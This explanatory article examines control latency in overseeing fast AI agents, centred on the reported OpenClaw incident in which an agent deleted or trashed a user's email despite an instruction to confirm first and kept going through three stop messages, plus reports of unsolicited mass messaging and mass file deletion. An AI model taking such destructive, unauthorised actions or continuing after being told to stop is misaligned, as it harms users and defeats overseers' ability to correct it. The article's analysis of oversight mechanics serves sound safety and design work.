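# Control latency and the loss of felt agency when people steer fast AI agents

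## What is control latency, and what does it mean to feel in control?

Control latency is the time from when an AI agent's work first needs correcting to when a correction changes what the agent does. An agent here is an AI system that carries out a task by taking a series of actions with software tools or a machine. Its overseer is the person who watches it and can correct or stop it. A correction is any message or command meant to change what a running agent does, including a stop. Engineers have long studied delay in the remote control of machines, and psychologists study the sense of agency, which is the experience of causing and controlling an event through one's own action. Fast AI agents give the two fields a common problem, because an agent can take many actions while a person is still reading about the first.

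Summer Yue, director of alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) at Meta Superintelligence Labs, ran into this problem in February 2026. She was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to sort her email. In a post on X dated 23 February, she wrote that it had raced through deleting her inbox although she had told it to confirm before acting, and that she could not stop it from her phone. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced the post and described her screenshot. At 6:00 PM Yue asked the agent what it was doing. She told it "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept issuing commands throughout, including one with a comment about looping until everything old was gone. Yue ran to the Mac mini that hosted it. According to a message of hers in The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes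 emails without permission*, the agent stopped only when she killed all the processes there.

Nearly all of this is Yue's own account. The screenshot establishes the order of the messages and their timing to the minute, but the rest depends on her word or on text the agent generated. For example, the figure of "hundreds of emails" comes from the agent's apology, which Landymore quotes in *Meta’s Head of AI Safety Just Made a Mistake*. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* gives the same figure as fact, but an AI system wrote that summary and the OECD does not present it as an official view. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) is worded more cautiously, saying the agent "reportedly" tried to delete emails, and is based on a single news article. Even "deleted" may be too strong, since the apology mentions trashing and archiving.

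### What runs when an agent runs

The language model in an agent only produces text. Some of that text is a tool call, a request for one action such as running a command or deleting an email. A separate program, the agent runtime, executes the request, adds the result to the conversation and sends the conversation back to the model, which writes its next request. This repeats until the model writes a final answer or something interrupts it. Yue's screenshot shows several tool calls, including a command that searched the inbox for up to 20 messages.

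OpenClaw supplies the runtime, which runs on the user's own computer and connects to chat apps such as WhatsApp (Krebs on Security, 2026). Landymore reports that Yue was using WhatsApp, so she could not stop the deletions directly from her phone. Each message had to reach the Mac mini, where the runtime had to pass it to the model at once, hold it in a queue, or recognise it as an order to stop. Killing the processes worked because it removed the runtime, and without a runtime nothing carries out a model's request to delete an email.

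The runtime also determines what text the model receives. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a conversation outgrows the window, OpenClaw replaces the older parts with a summary, a process called compaction. According to Yue, her workflow had run well for weeks on a small "toy" inbox, but her real inbox was big enough to trigger compaction, and the summary left out her instruction to wait for approval. This explanation is plausible. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* points out that she had given the rule in the chat and not in the memory file, whose contents survive compaction. Yue was not sure that compaction fully explained what happened. In replies that appear in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she wrote that she had earlier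 removed every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files, and might have missed one.

The agent's apology does not show whether compaction had erased the original rule. The agent wrote that it remembered the rule and had violated it, but Yue's question had just restated the rule, so the model could have given that answer either way.

Compaction would explain only why the deletions began. Control latency concerns why they continued after Yue had ordered the agent to stop three times. According to Tom's Hardware, commenters told Yue that OpenClaw has a hard-coded response to a plain "stop" message. If they were right, her longer messages may have failed to trigger that response and gone to the model as ordinary conversation.

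### Four delays and a formula

Control latency has four parts. Noticing (T_notice) starts when the agent first goes wrong and ends when the overseer realises it. Deciding (T_decide) covers working out what to do and typing the message or reaching for the button. Delivery (T_deliver) lasts until the correction arrives at the part of the system that can act on it, which is the runtime for a stop and the model for a new instruction. Taking effect (T_effect) is whatever time passes after that before the agent's actions change, for instance while a command that has already started runs to its end. If the agent takes r actions per second, the number of actions N that it takes before the correction works is:

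N = r × (T_notice + T_decide + T_deliver + T_effect)

To see how the parts add up, suppose an agent is wrongly deleting 2 emails a second. The overseer either types a chat message or presses a button that halts the runtime directly.

| Part of the delay | Message in a chat | Direct stop |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | 20 s, 40 deletions | 20 s, 40 deletions |
| Deciding and typing or pressing | 10 s, 20 deletions | 3 s, 6 deletions |
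| Delivery and taking effect | 30 s, 60 deletions | 1 s, 2 deletions |
| Total | 60 s, 120 deletions | 24 s, 48 deletions |

The direct stop saves 72 emails. Of the 48 it doesn't save, 40 are lost before the overseer notices anything. Delivering the stop command instantly would save at most 2 more emails, while halving the time she takes to notice would save 20.

Yue's case only partly fits the scheme. She had noticed something by 6:00, but the screenshot does not show when the deletions started. Her first order came about a minute after her first question. Her messages from then on have no measurable delivery or effect time because, by her account, none of them worked. The delay lasted until she reached the Mac mini, and her run to it counts as delivery time.

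The formula is a simple count that assumes a constant rate. If the rate varies, N = ∫ r(t) dt, taken from the first wrong action to the moment the correction works. N also cannot exceed the number of things there are to act on, so an agent cannot delete 120 emails from an inbox of 80. N doesn't measure harm, which depends partly on whether an action can be undone. The owner of an inbox may be able to recover a deleted email from the trash, but nobody can take back a text message that a stranger has read. The Daily Star mentions such a case, reported earlier by Bloomberg, in which the software engineer Chris Boyd gave OpenClaw access to his iMessage account and the agent sent more than 500 unsolicited messages.

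### How fast agents act in late 2026

Companies and testers publish how fast models generate text, which allows a rough estimate of whether 2 actions a second is realistic, though it doesn't measure how fast agents act. They measure speed in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* lists Anthropic's strongest public model, at its highest effort setting, at 103 tokens per second. Anthropic also sells a Fast mode that generates text up to 2.5 times faster at double the token price, according to Franzen's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, GPT-6.1 Sol Ultrafast generates up to 300 tokens per second, eight times the standard speed, according to *OpenAI开发者工具升级* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 on OpenAI's October update.

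Some services are faster. The chip company Cerebras advertises up to 750 tokens per second for an earlier OpenAI model, initially for selected customers (Er, 2026, *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast*). OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark* (2026) reports more than 1,000 tokens per second for a smaller coding model.

If a short tool call takes 50 tokens, 103 tokens per second allows about 2 calls a second, 300 allows 6, and 750 allows 15. These are upper limits, because the runtime also has to execute each call and return the result, and the model may reason at length before it acts. Artificial Analysis found that Fable 5.2 at that setting took nearly four minutes to produce the first token of an answer and averaged 44 minutes per benchmark task. An agent like that may do nothing visible for minutes and then issue a run of calls within seconds. Its average rate would be low, but the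 rate during the burst is the one that matters to the overseer.

A single tool call can also make many changes. One developer alleges that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, wrote a clean-up script that mishandled certain links between Windows folders. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* covers the allegation, and a French article on Developpez.com, *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes*, puts the count at 48,218 files, or about 468 a second. At that rate, the 24-second direct stop from the invented example would have come after about 11,200 deletions, and the 60-second message after about 28,000. In the formula, r should therefore count changes to the overseer's files, mail or accounts, however few tool calls produced them. Two a second is a fair figure for an agent that deletes emails one call at a time, but much too low for one that writes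 a script to do it.

Generation speeds are still rising. In *OpenAI高管预判*, 许 reports an interview with Tibo Sottiaux, the head of Codex, who said OpenAI's ordinary speed had risen about 60% in three months. He also expected the company's fastest mode, then up to 14 times normal speed, to be close to the default within one or two years. The overseer in the example has a 24-second delay, 20 seconds of which she spends on noticing. If deletions sped up 14-fold along with the text, she would have to cut the whole delay to 1.7 seconds to keep the loss at 48 emails.

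### Control, the feeling of control, and responsibility

Everyday talk of being "in control" of an agent runs together three things that can come apart.

Actual control is the power to change what the agent does in time to affect the outcome. It comes in degrees, and we can test for it by asking whether the result would have been different if the overseer had sent a different correction, or none. By Yue's account, neither would have changed the result for at least two minutes or so after her first order.

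Felt agency, also called the sense of agency, is something a person experiences. It includes both an immediate feeling that accompanies an action and a considered judgement about whether one caused the result, and psychologists measure the two by different methods. Yue's statement that she could not stop the agent from her phone is a considered judgement, and we can infer little from it about what she felt as she pressed send. Someone can have felt agency without actual control, as when they send a stop message, see it appear in the chat and relax although the runtime has not yet acted on it. An overseer can also exercise control without felt agency, as when a limit she set last month blocks a deletion today.

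Responsibility is a judgement about which people or organisations can properly answer for what the agent did, and which should put it right. It depends partly on actual control, but also on choices made long before anything went wrong, such as connecting an agent to a real inbox or shipping a runtime without a reliable way to stop the agent.

Yue took the blame and called the episode a "rookie mistake". The AI Incident Database entry spreads the blame more widely, naming OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, among the alleged developers and listing Yue as both a deployer of the system and someone it harmed. Ahmed (2026), in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, uses her case to ask whether the user, the developer or a lack of regulation is at fault. He quotes Kate Crawford, a research professor at the University of Southern California, who uses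 "accountability laundering" to describe companies disowning a result by blaming the algorithm. She wants audits that trace the whole chain of an agent's actions and show who is responsible for what went wrong. Control latency makes such audits more necessary, because an overseer can look responsible for damage she had no time to prevent if a log records that she had a stop button, or even that she pressed it.

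## What holds up a correction between the person and the running agent?

A chat message sent to a running agent can wait in several places before the agent's actions change. A chat app first has to carry it to the computer that hosts the agent. The runtime may then hold it in a queue until the agent finishes its whole job, and a message that gets past the queue usually waits for the current tool call to end. The model then has to read the message and request a different action. OpenClaw's developers have documented these waits in detail, and one setting in the software can change the delay from a few seconds to the full length of the job.

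### From the phone to the model

Suppose an agent is archiving old email and its overseer types "Leave the invoices alone" into WhatsApp. The message goes to OpenClaw's gateway, a program on the host computer that connects chat apps to the agent. Everything the agent does between receiving a message and giving its final answer is called a run, or a turn in some products. The gateway allows only one run at a time in each conversation because, according to OpenClaw's *Command queue*, overlapping runs would compete for the same session data and logs. The overseer's message therefore cannot start a new run while the archiving run is under way.

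At this point she may see signs of progress although nothing has changed for the agent. In chat apps that have a "typing" indicator, OpenClaw turns it on as soon as a message joins the queue. On Matrix, another chat network, version 2026.2.24-beta.1 moved the read receipt earlier, so that OpenClaw sends it when the message arrives, before any processing (OpenClaw, 2026). According to OpenClaw's *Steering queue*, neither a visible message nor an acknowledgement means that the running agent has taken the message in.

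The queue mode determines what happens next. In steer mode, the current default, the runtime tries to pass the message to the model during the run. It can do so only when it next calls the model, because each call uses the conversation as it stood when the call began. The message therefore waits while the model finishes writing its current request and, in most cases, while the runtime carries that request out.

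### Why the current tool call finishes first

A model can issue several tool calls in one request, such as one to archive newsletters, one to archive receipts and one to archive invoices. If the overseer's message arrives during the newsletters call, ordinary steering in OpenClaw lets that call finish. The conversation must contain a result for every call the model issued, and stopping a call halfway could leave some emails moved with no record of which ones.

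What happens to the receipts and invoices depends on how the runtime makes the calls. If it makes them in sequence, it checks for new messages before each call after the first. When it finds the overseer's message, it skips the remaining calls, so the invoices stay where they are. It gives the model the stand-in result "Skipped to process an incoming message." for each skipped call, then adds the overseer's message. The model's next request can take account of what ran, what did not and what she wants.

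When the runtime makes the three calls in parallel, all of them have started by the time the message arrives. It can't skip any, so the invoices go into the archive. The runtime checks for messages only after the slowest call has ended.

A message can't prevent the first call in a sequence either. OpenClaw starts that call without checking for messages, so that a new message doesn't discard a plan before any of it has run. If the first call is a bulk deletion, a correction that arrives just before it begins won't stop it.

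These rules have changed more than once. According to OpenClaw's *Command Queue* (2026), in January 2026 a steering message cancelled any pending calls once the current one ended. According to a later version of OpenClaw's *Steering queue*, the runtime ran the model's whole batch of calls before checking for messages. In the current version, it checks between calls again. An overseer who learned in January that a message would stop the remaining calls would have been wrong some months later, even though the mode was still called "steer".

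A single long tool call can also delay a correction. If the call is a shell command that loops through an inbox, a steering message waits until the loop finishes. OpenClaw sets no default time limit on this wait and keeps the message queued even when a tool runs for more than two minutes.

In OpenClaw's browser interface, a person can skip the wait by clicking a "Send now" link below the waiting message. The documentation describes no equivalent in WhatsApp. Clicking the link interrupts the running tools without ending the run, and the model then receives the message with a note that the user interrupted the tools. Some tools don't support this, including commands that the agent has deliberately put in the background, and the interface then shows "Steering…" instead of the link. If the agent is only waiting for a background command, "Send now" ends the wait and the command keeps running.

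### Steer, followup, collect and interrupt

Steer is one of four modes. In followup mode, the runtime holds each message until the run ends and then starts a new run for it. Collect mode also waits for the run to end, but combines the waiting messages into one new run where it can. In interrupt mode, the runtime ends the current run and starts a new one with the newest message.

Even in steer mode, a message may not reach the agent during its run. If the runtime cannot accept a message mid-run, the message waits until the run ends, as it would in followup mode. If a call to the model fails while a steering message is waiting, OpenClaw retries the original task first and then gives the message its own run, so the agent may resume the work that the overseer wanted to change.

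Group chats can also delay a correction. By default, a colleague who spots a mistake can steer a run that someone else started. If an administrator turns this off, the colleague's message waits for a separate run, with no warning that it has not reached the current one.

Waiting messages can also get lost. OpenClaw holds up to 20 per conversation. When the queue overflows, it drops the oldest and by default keeps short summaries of them for a later run. Users can instead set it to drop the oldest without a summary or to refuse the newest. Refusing the newest works poorly for corrections because the latest message from a worried overseer is probably the most urgent.

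The timeline below uses invented times to show what happens to the same correction in each mode. The correction, a message about the invoices, reaches the runtime at 0 seconds, 4 seconds after the newsletters call started. The newsletters and receipts calls take 10 seconds each, and the invoices call takes 20. The runtime needs 1 second to shut down running work, and the model needs 4 seconds to read new text and request an action. Without a correction, the run would end at 120 seconds.

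| Mode or command | Old plan ends | Model receives the message | First corrected action |
|---|---|---|---|
| interrupt | 1 s | 1 s | 5 s |
| steer, with "Send now" clicked at 2 s | 3 s | 3 s | 7 s |
| steer, calls in sequence | 6 s | 6 s | 10 s |
| steer, calls in parallel | 16 s | 16 s | 20 s |
| followup or collect | 120 s | 120 s | 124 s |
| /stop, sent instead of the message | 1 s | never | none |

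If the agent kept changing two emails a second under the old plan, it would change 2 more before a correction took effect in interrupt mode, 12 more with steering between sequential calls, and 240 more in collect mode. Speeding up the chat app would hardly help an overseer whose agent is in collect mode, because almost all of her delay comes from waiting for the run to finish.

Interrupt mode looks best on these figures, but any message sent in this mode ends the run wherever it happens to be, even if the overseer only types "good so far".

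### Redirecting an agent and stopping it

A steering message gives the model new text, which may change its next requests. A stop command goes to the runtime, which ends the run without involving the model. In OpenClaw, /stop takes a separate path from ordinary messages. When it covers a whole conversation, the runtime cancels waiting messages before the active run, because a waiting message could otherwise start a new run before the stop is complete.

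The wording of a request to stop matters because a request in ordinary language reaches the model as part of the conversation, while the runtime keeps executing the model's next actions. OpenClaw warns that such a request, whether queued or steered, does not confirm that the run has stopped, whereas a stop command reports what happened.

OpenClaw softens the rule by treating certain phrases as stop commands. OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* currently lists "stop", "please stop", "halt" and about 15 other English phrases, each of which works only if it is the entire message. "Stop deleting my emails" is not on the list, so it would go to the model as an ordinary steering message. The overseer could not easily tell from her phone that the three extra words had kept her message from being treated as a stop command.

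Even a genuine stop can leave work running. The agent may have started a background process, such as a long script, and OpenClaw tells users to have the agent kill it with a separate command. An overseer who has just stopped an agent may therefore have to send it a new message to end that process. Until late April 2026, a program that asked OpenClaw to end a run could also get a reply while the run was still shutting down, so it could have reported a stop before the agent had halted. OpenClaw (2026) lists a fix for this in the notes for version 2026.4.29, along with a fix for messages to Codex that OpenClaw had acknowledged as queued and then dropped when the run ended.

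### The default mode in February 2026

OpenClaw changed its default mode twice in about four months. In late December 2025, a message from WhatsApp or Telegram interrupted the current run by default, according to OpenClaw's *Command Queue* (2025). By 3 January 2026, the repository's version of that file listed collect as the default for every chat app. OpenSkyNet, a project that copied OpenClaw's code, preserves the 16 January text in its own *Command Queue* (2026), and collect is still the default there. Steer became the default in version 2026.4.29, and OpenClaw lists the change among that version's highlights.

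The January default could explain why Summer Yue was unable to stop her agent by phone in February. Collect would have held her messages until the run ended, unless the runtime recognised one of them as a stop command. At the time it recognised only /stop or a message consisting entirely of "stop", "esc", "abort", "wait", "exit" or "interrupt". Those six words appear in the code that OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases* replaced. None of Yue's messages matched a recognised command. A plain "stop" would have worked, but apparently not "stop!", because the runtime did not yet ignore trailing punctuation.

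On this account, the model never received her orders while it was deleting, so it did not disobey them. The December default would have served her better, because her first message, which only asked what was going on, would have ended the run at 6:00.

However, Yue's version and settings are unknown. If she had chosen steer mode, her messages should have reached the model between the commands in her screenshot, and the model would have had to continue despite them. A long loop inside one command could have delayed a steering message, but not across several commands. The January default explains the screenshot with the fewest assumptions. A log of when the model received each message would settle the question.

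OpenClaw's developers responded within days. They added "stop openclaw" and "stop don't do anything" to the list, and their note on the change gave "STOP OPENCLAW!!!" as an example. In the tests for that change, "do not do that" still counted as ordinary conversation, but by the time of the release the developers had made it a stop phrase too, so all three of Yue's orders would now end a run. They had also added stop words in Spanish, French, Chinese, Hindi, Arabic and other languages.

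### Messages to other agents during a run

Other companies' agents offer similar choices, but with different defaults and different keys for selecting them. The documentation below doesn't include measured delays. It describes what the developers intended, and bugs can make the software behave differently.

In Codex, pressing Enter during a run used to queue a message for the next turn. Ibrahim's *Make steer stable by default* describes the change that made Enter submit the message immediately. Users who want a message to wait now press Tab, according to OpenAI's *Codex CLI features*. Cunningham's *tui*, a later change to Codex's text interface, describes a bug that could still delay a message until the next turn if the user pressed Enter while the model was generating text.

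A correction can also reach Codex just too late, after the run has ended. Lin (2026), in *feat(app-server): turn/steer API*, introduced a dedicated way for other programs to steer Codex, which returns an error if no turn is active. The sending program can then detect that it missed the run, and doesn't start a new one by accident. OpenClaw uses this route when it hands work to Codex. It gathers messages for half a second by default and sends them together, and Codex includes them in its next call to the model.

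The same message, typed during a task, can steer GitHub's coding agent, Copilot, in one product and wait in a queue in another. In the command-line version, GitHub treats anything a user types during a task as steering and offers no separate queue, though an earlier version of its documentation described both options. In the software kit for building Copilot into other products, GitHub makes queueing the default because it considers queueing predictable and not disruptive to work in progress. To steer, a developer has to label a message "immediate". The message then enters the conversation before the next model call, but after any tool call the agent has already committed to. If the turn ends first, the message moves to the front of the queue.

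The earlier Copilot page also mentions feedback that a user gives when rejecting a request to use a tool. This correction avoids the race for that action, because the tool call cannot go ahead until the user answers.

Replit, whose agent builds apps from a description, makes steering the default and lets users switch to queueing. A key combination reverses the setting for one message, a "Steer now" option moves a queued message into the current turn, and a Stop button interrupts the turn. The agent works through its queue only while the user has the project open on a desktop or phone, so closing the project can delay a queued correction further.

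According to OpenClaw, when it hands work for Claude to Anthropic's program on the user's own computer, that program accepts text during a run but not images. The program's own scheduling determines whether the text joins the current answer or starts another one within the same run, and steering does not interrupt a running tool. The coding agent Kiro likewise delivers a steering message at the "next safe point", without interrupting an action in progress. While the message is waiting, the user can press Escape or Ctrl+C to make Kiro cancel the current work and start on the message, much as OpenClaw's interrupt mode does.

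All of these products except Replit, whose documentation does not cover tool calls, deliver an ordinary steering message only between actions or between model calls. This suggests that the wait comes from the way agents work, and that a faster model will shorten it only when the model is the slow part, not when the agent is running a two-minute shell command.

### Subagents

An agent can hand parts of its work to subagents, which have their own conversations and runs. If the overseer tells the main agent to leave the invoices alone, a subagent already archiving them does not receive her message. The main agent has to pass it on, or she has to address the subagent herself. A third-party guide, OpenClaw Playbook, gives a separate command for addressing a subagent directly, /subagents steer.

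The more subagents are running, the more they can change during each second of delay. OpenClaw lets one conversation run eight ordinary subagents at once by default, and a "swarm" of subagents that collect results can have 32. If eight subagents each change two emails a second, r in the formula for control latency is 16 instead of 2 for a single agent, and 160 emails change during a 10-second delay instead of 20. Version 2026.2.15 also allowed subagents to start their own subagents (OpenClaw, 2026), so a correction may have to pass through another level.

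A stop reaches further than a steering message. According to the user guide in the February code change, /stop ends the current run and any subagent runs that came from it, and the reply gives the number stopped. If the overseer thought five subagents were running and sees that only three were stopped, she knows to look for the others.

When a subagent finishes, its report also enters the main agent's conversation at the same point as a steering message, and can make the runtime skip the remaining calls in a sequence. OpenClaw may hide these reports from the chat. An overseer who sees "Skipped" just after sending a correction could easily conclude that her message got through, when a subagent's report caused the skip. This kind of traffic is growing. Anthropic's *Week 32 · August 3–7, 2026* (2026) announced that separate Claude Code sessions can message each other.

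### Compaction

When compaction summarises a long conversation, it can drop an instruction that the agent has already received. Yue thought this had happened to her instruction, which Willison quotes as "don't action until I tell you to". It was one clause in a request, and the agent then added pages of email to the conversation. A summary could leave out that clause, describe the rest of the task correctly and still look complete. This is one person's explanation of one failure, so it doesn't show how often compaction drops instructions.

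A correction can disappear in the same way. Say the overseer writes "Leave the invoices alone" at ten o'clock, and the agent complies. By eleven, the message is old enough for compaction to summarise it. If the summary omits the instruction, the agent may start archiving invoices again, and the overseer has to notice the mistake a second time. Her phone still displays the original message, so she has good reason to think the instruction still applies.

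Compaction, which summarises a long conversation, can also delay a new message. OpenClaw can still accept steering when compaction happens automatically during a run. When a user starts compaction manually in Codex, however, Codex refuses steering until compaction finishes, and OpenClaw holds the message until then. The command to compact may also have to wait in Codex. OpenAI's *Slash commands in Codex CLI* lists compaction among the uses of typed commands, and a command entered with Tab during a task waits for the next turn.

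OpenClaw users have some warning of when a conversation will be summarized and some influence over the summary. The /status command shows how much of the available context the conversation has filled, and /compact starts a summary early, with optional instructions. Before starting an agent on a large inbox, an overseer could use /compact to ask for a summary that keeps her limits, then read it to check that they are there.

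## How long do people take to notice a problem and step in?

An overseer has to notice a problem and decide what to do about it before a correction can enter any queue. The email example used invented times for both steps. Researchers have measured this human delay in partly self-driving cars, whose drivers must sometimes take back control at short notice. The evidence on AI agents comes from usage records, a few small studies and some incidents, and it shows more about how often people step in than how quickly.

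### Taking over from an automated car

Takeover time is the time from a warning, or from the event that calls for action, until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button to take control. In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 520 average takeover times from 129 studies, almost all of them in driving simulators. In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) give the overall average as 2.72 seconds, with individual averages from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

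Much of that range depends on how much time the drivers had. In the slowest case, drivers had a 60-second countdown and took over after 19.8 seconds on average. Drivers who had to brake for a bright red stop sign took 0.87 seconds. Zhang and colleagues also cite an earlier review by Eriksson and Stanton, in which drivers given 3 seconds took 1.14 seconds on average and drivers given 7 seconds took 3.04. Takeover times partly reflect how urgent people think the situation is, so an overseer who thinks a mistake is minor will probably also respond more slowly.

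Drivers also took over sooner if they had done so earlier in the experiment, and if the warning used sound or vibration rather than only a visual signal. Holding a phone or looking at another task slowed them down. *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, found that takeover alerts cut takeover time by 64.7%. An agent that is deleting the wrong emails usually sets off no alert, because the software has not detected a mistake. The 2.72 seconds is therefore closest to the time an overseer might need after an alert, and does not include the time spent finding the mistake.

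Even in cars, the warning can come too late. In road tests reported in *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, one car warned its driver an average of 0.56 seconds before leaving its lane, and another 0.47 seconds before.

Average takeover times also hide the drivers who need far longer than the rest. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, point out that collisions are outliers of this kind, and that the meta-analysis measured how soon drivers took over, not how well.

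Drivers who take over quickly may do it badly. *How Does Approaching a Lead Vehicle and Monitoring Request Affect Drivers’ Takeover* reports a simulator experiment in which participants were busy with another task when the car asked them to take over. Between 17.9% and 25.6% took control before looking back at the road, so for a moment neither driver nor car was watching it. When the car had first asked them to monitor the road, fewer than 2.6% did this.

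Steering and speed can stay unsettled after the driver has taken control. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* calls the period in which the driver deals with the emergency and gets used to driving again "stabilization". It cites one study in which some drivers braked but could do nothing more to prevent a collision. In two others, drivers were so unlikely to stabilise the car in certain situations that the researchers recommended having it stop by itself without asking the driver. Takeover time therefore understates how long a person needs to be properly in control. By analogy, an overseer can press a stop button within seconds of an alert, but she needs longer to find out what the agent has done and write a useful correction.

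Attention also declines when there is little to do. People miss more rare signals the longer they keep watch, which psychologists call the "vigilance decrement." Liang and colleagues list long passive monitoring among the causes of driver fatigue, which leaves people with less mental capacity to work out what is happening on the road. They also found that more notice helps only up to a point. Very early requests to take over can dull a driver's alertness or seem like false alarms. The overseer of an agent that rarely makes mistakes is in a similar position, watching long stretches of correct work for an occasional error.

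### How Claude Code users watch and interrupt

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how people oversaw Claude Code in late 2025 and early 2026. The median turn, from when Claude started working to when it stopped, lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September to over 45 minutes in early January and then fell somewhat.

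Short and long turns are hard to oversee for different reasons. An overseer who needs a minute to notice a mistake and type a correction can't step in during a 45-second turn, so she can only repair the result. In a 45-minute turn she has plenty of time to step in, provided she is still paying attention when the mistake happens.

Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval, which lets Claude act without asking permission, in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns among users with around 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced users.

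Anthropic interprets this as a shift to active monitoring. New users approve each action in advance, so they have little need to interrupt, while experienced users let Claude work and step in when something goes wrong. Experienced users may also have learned to recognise when they need to step in.

The same figures could also mean, less reassuringly, that experienced users simply check fewer steps. Someone who turns on auto-approval can no longer refuse an action before it happens, so she may later interrupt some actions she would have refused. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more input, and that Claude Code's default settings steered new users towards approving each step. A related pattern appears in agents that Anthropic's customers built, where a person was involved in some way in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most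 complex.

The two readings could both be true, since a user can watch the work as a whole more closely while checking fewer of its steps. Choosing between them would require a count of the mistakes that nobody interrupted, but the data include only the interruptions.

Users also interrupt for reasons other than correcting Claude. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32%. Claude was slow, had hung or was doing too much in 17%. Users had received enough help in 7%, wanted to take the next step themselves in another 7%, and changed their requirements in 5%. If the 32% also holds for experienced users, they interrupted to add context or correct Claude in only about 3% of turns.

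At Anthropic, human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Staff may have stepped in less because there was less to correct. Claude also stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. When an agent stops to ask, the overseer doesn't have to notice the problem first, but this works only if the agent detects its own uncertainty. Anthropic warns that Claude may not ask at the right moments.

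These results come from one company, and the Claude Code figures mostly cover software work, which is unusually easy to test before release. Claude classified the reasons for interruptions, and the researchers could not inspect the sessions by hand because of privacy rules.

Later figures show how much users have to watch. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. A typical session had about four turns, and each prompt led to around 10 actions on average and sometimes to more than 100. When the user appeared to be a novice at the task, a prompt typically led to about 5 actions and 600 words of output, compared with 12 actions and 3,200 words for an expert.

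The average output was 2,400 words per turn. At an assumed reading speed of 240 words a minute, an overseer would need 10 minutes to read an average turn and more than 13 minutes to read one of a typical expert's turns. Few people are likely to read everything while the agent works, so whether they notice a mistake depends on where they happen to look.

### What overseers see while an agent works

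For *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) recorded 20 people as each did 20 tasks with an agent that operates a web browser. Ten tasks were the same for everyone, such as finding a round trip from Phoenix to Miami for at most $2,000, and the participants chose the other ten. They could pause the agent, act in its place and hand control back.

On the shared tasks, the agent took an average of 7.1 steps and the person 1.6. People stepped in when the agent clicked the wrong thing, got stuck in a loop, or could not handle a drop-down menu or a captcha. Some stopped it in advance because they had seen it make the same mistake before. Others intervened over preferences they had never stated. For example, participants who asked for toothpaste often did not name a brand until they saw the agent choosing one they didn't want. A faster alert would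 not help here, because the person discovers what she wants by watching.

Guo and colleagues sorted the participants into four groups. Some rarely intervened, some took over late and finished the task themselves, some stepped in often and alternated with the agent, and some made brief, early corrections and handed control back. With only 20 participants, the study is too small to show how common each style is. Still, the differences suggest that an average noticing time would describe few overseers well.

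The agent in this study was slow enough for participants to follow each step. It took 93.1 seconds to complete 7.1 steps, or about 13 seconds each. An agent that deletes two emails a second would delete 26 in those 13 seconds. The study is therefore better evidence of why people intervene than of whether they could keep up with a fast agent.

Many people don't watch continuously. For *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people at a large technology company who use agents daily and wait from 15 seconds to several minutes for them. Ten said they often watched the agent to catch errors, and one had stopped a run after seeing the agent look in the wrong folder. But most found the running record of the agent's reasoning and actions hard to follow. One participant said "I don't know what it's doing" and trusted the agent by default. Another regularly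 missed the end of a run, even when watching for it.

Eleven of the 12 also switched to other work while they waited, and seven turned to their phones or social media. Pu and colleagues cite a guideline from earlier research that people lose attention after a delay of about ten seconds. The median Claude Code turn lasts more than four times as long.

The same researchers then built Sidecar, a second chat beside the main one that points out decisions the agent has made on its own. Sixteen people made a web app and a video, with and without Sidecar. With it, they spent less time away from the task and felt more involved in what the agent was doing. They also noticed gaps in their instructions that they would otherwise have found only in the finished product. However, they reported a higher mental workload, partly because they had to work out how Sidecar's suggestions related to the main conversation.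 The study did not test whether they caught the agent's errors sooner.

Watching closely doesn't guarantee that people catch a harmful action. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* with 16 kinds of dark pattern, web designs that manipulate users, such as boxes ticked in advance or options that are hard to find. They first tried six agents without supervision. One agent, whose task was to subscribe to a content creator, agreed to personalised advertising because the page made that look necessary. Agents often failed to recognise the manipulation, and even when they did, they tended to put finishing the task first.

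In the second phase, the researchers compared the best-performing agent with people working alone and with people overseeing that agent. The overseers could watch each action, override it and let the agent resume. Their supervision helped the agent avoid more of the dark patterns, but not all of them. It also added to the overseers' mental load and narrowed their attention to part of the screen. People working alone fell for dark patterns through habit and mental shortcuts, which may explain some of what the overseers missed. Someone who would overlook a pre-ticked box when shopping alone may also overlook it when supervising an agent.

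### Approval fatigue

An agent that asks before each action protects its overseer only if she reads the requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people get so many requests that they stop paying close attention to what they approve. It reports that Claude Code users accepted 93% of requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%.

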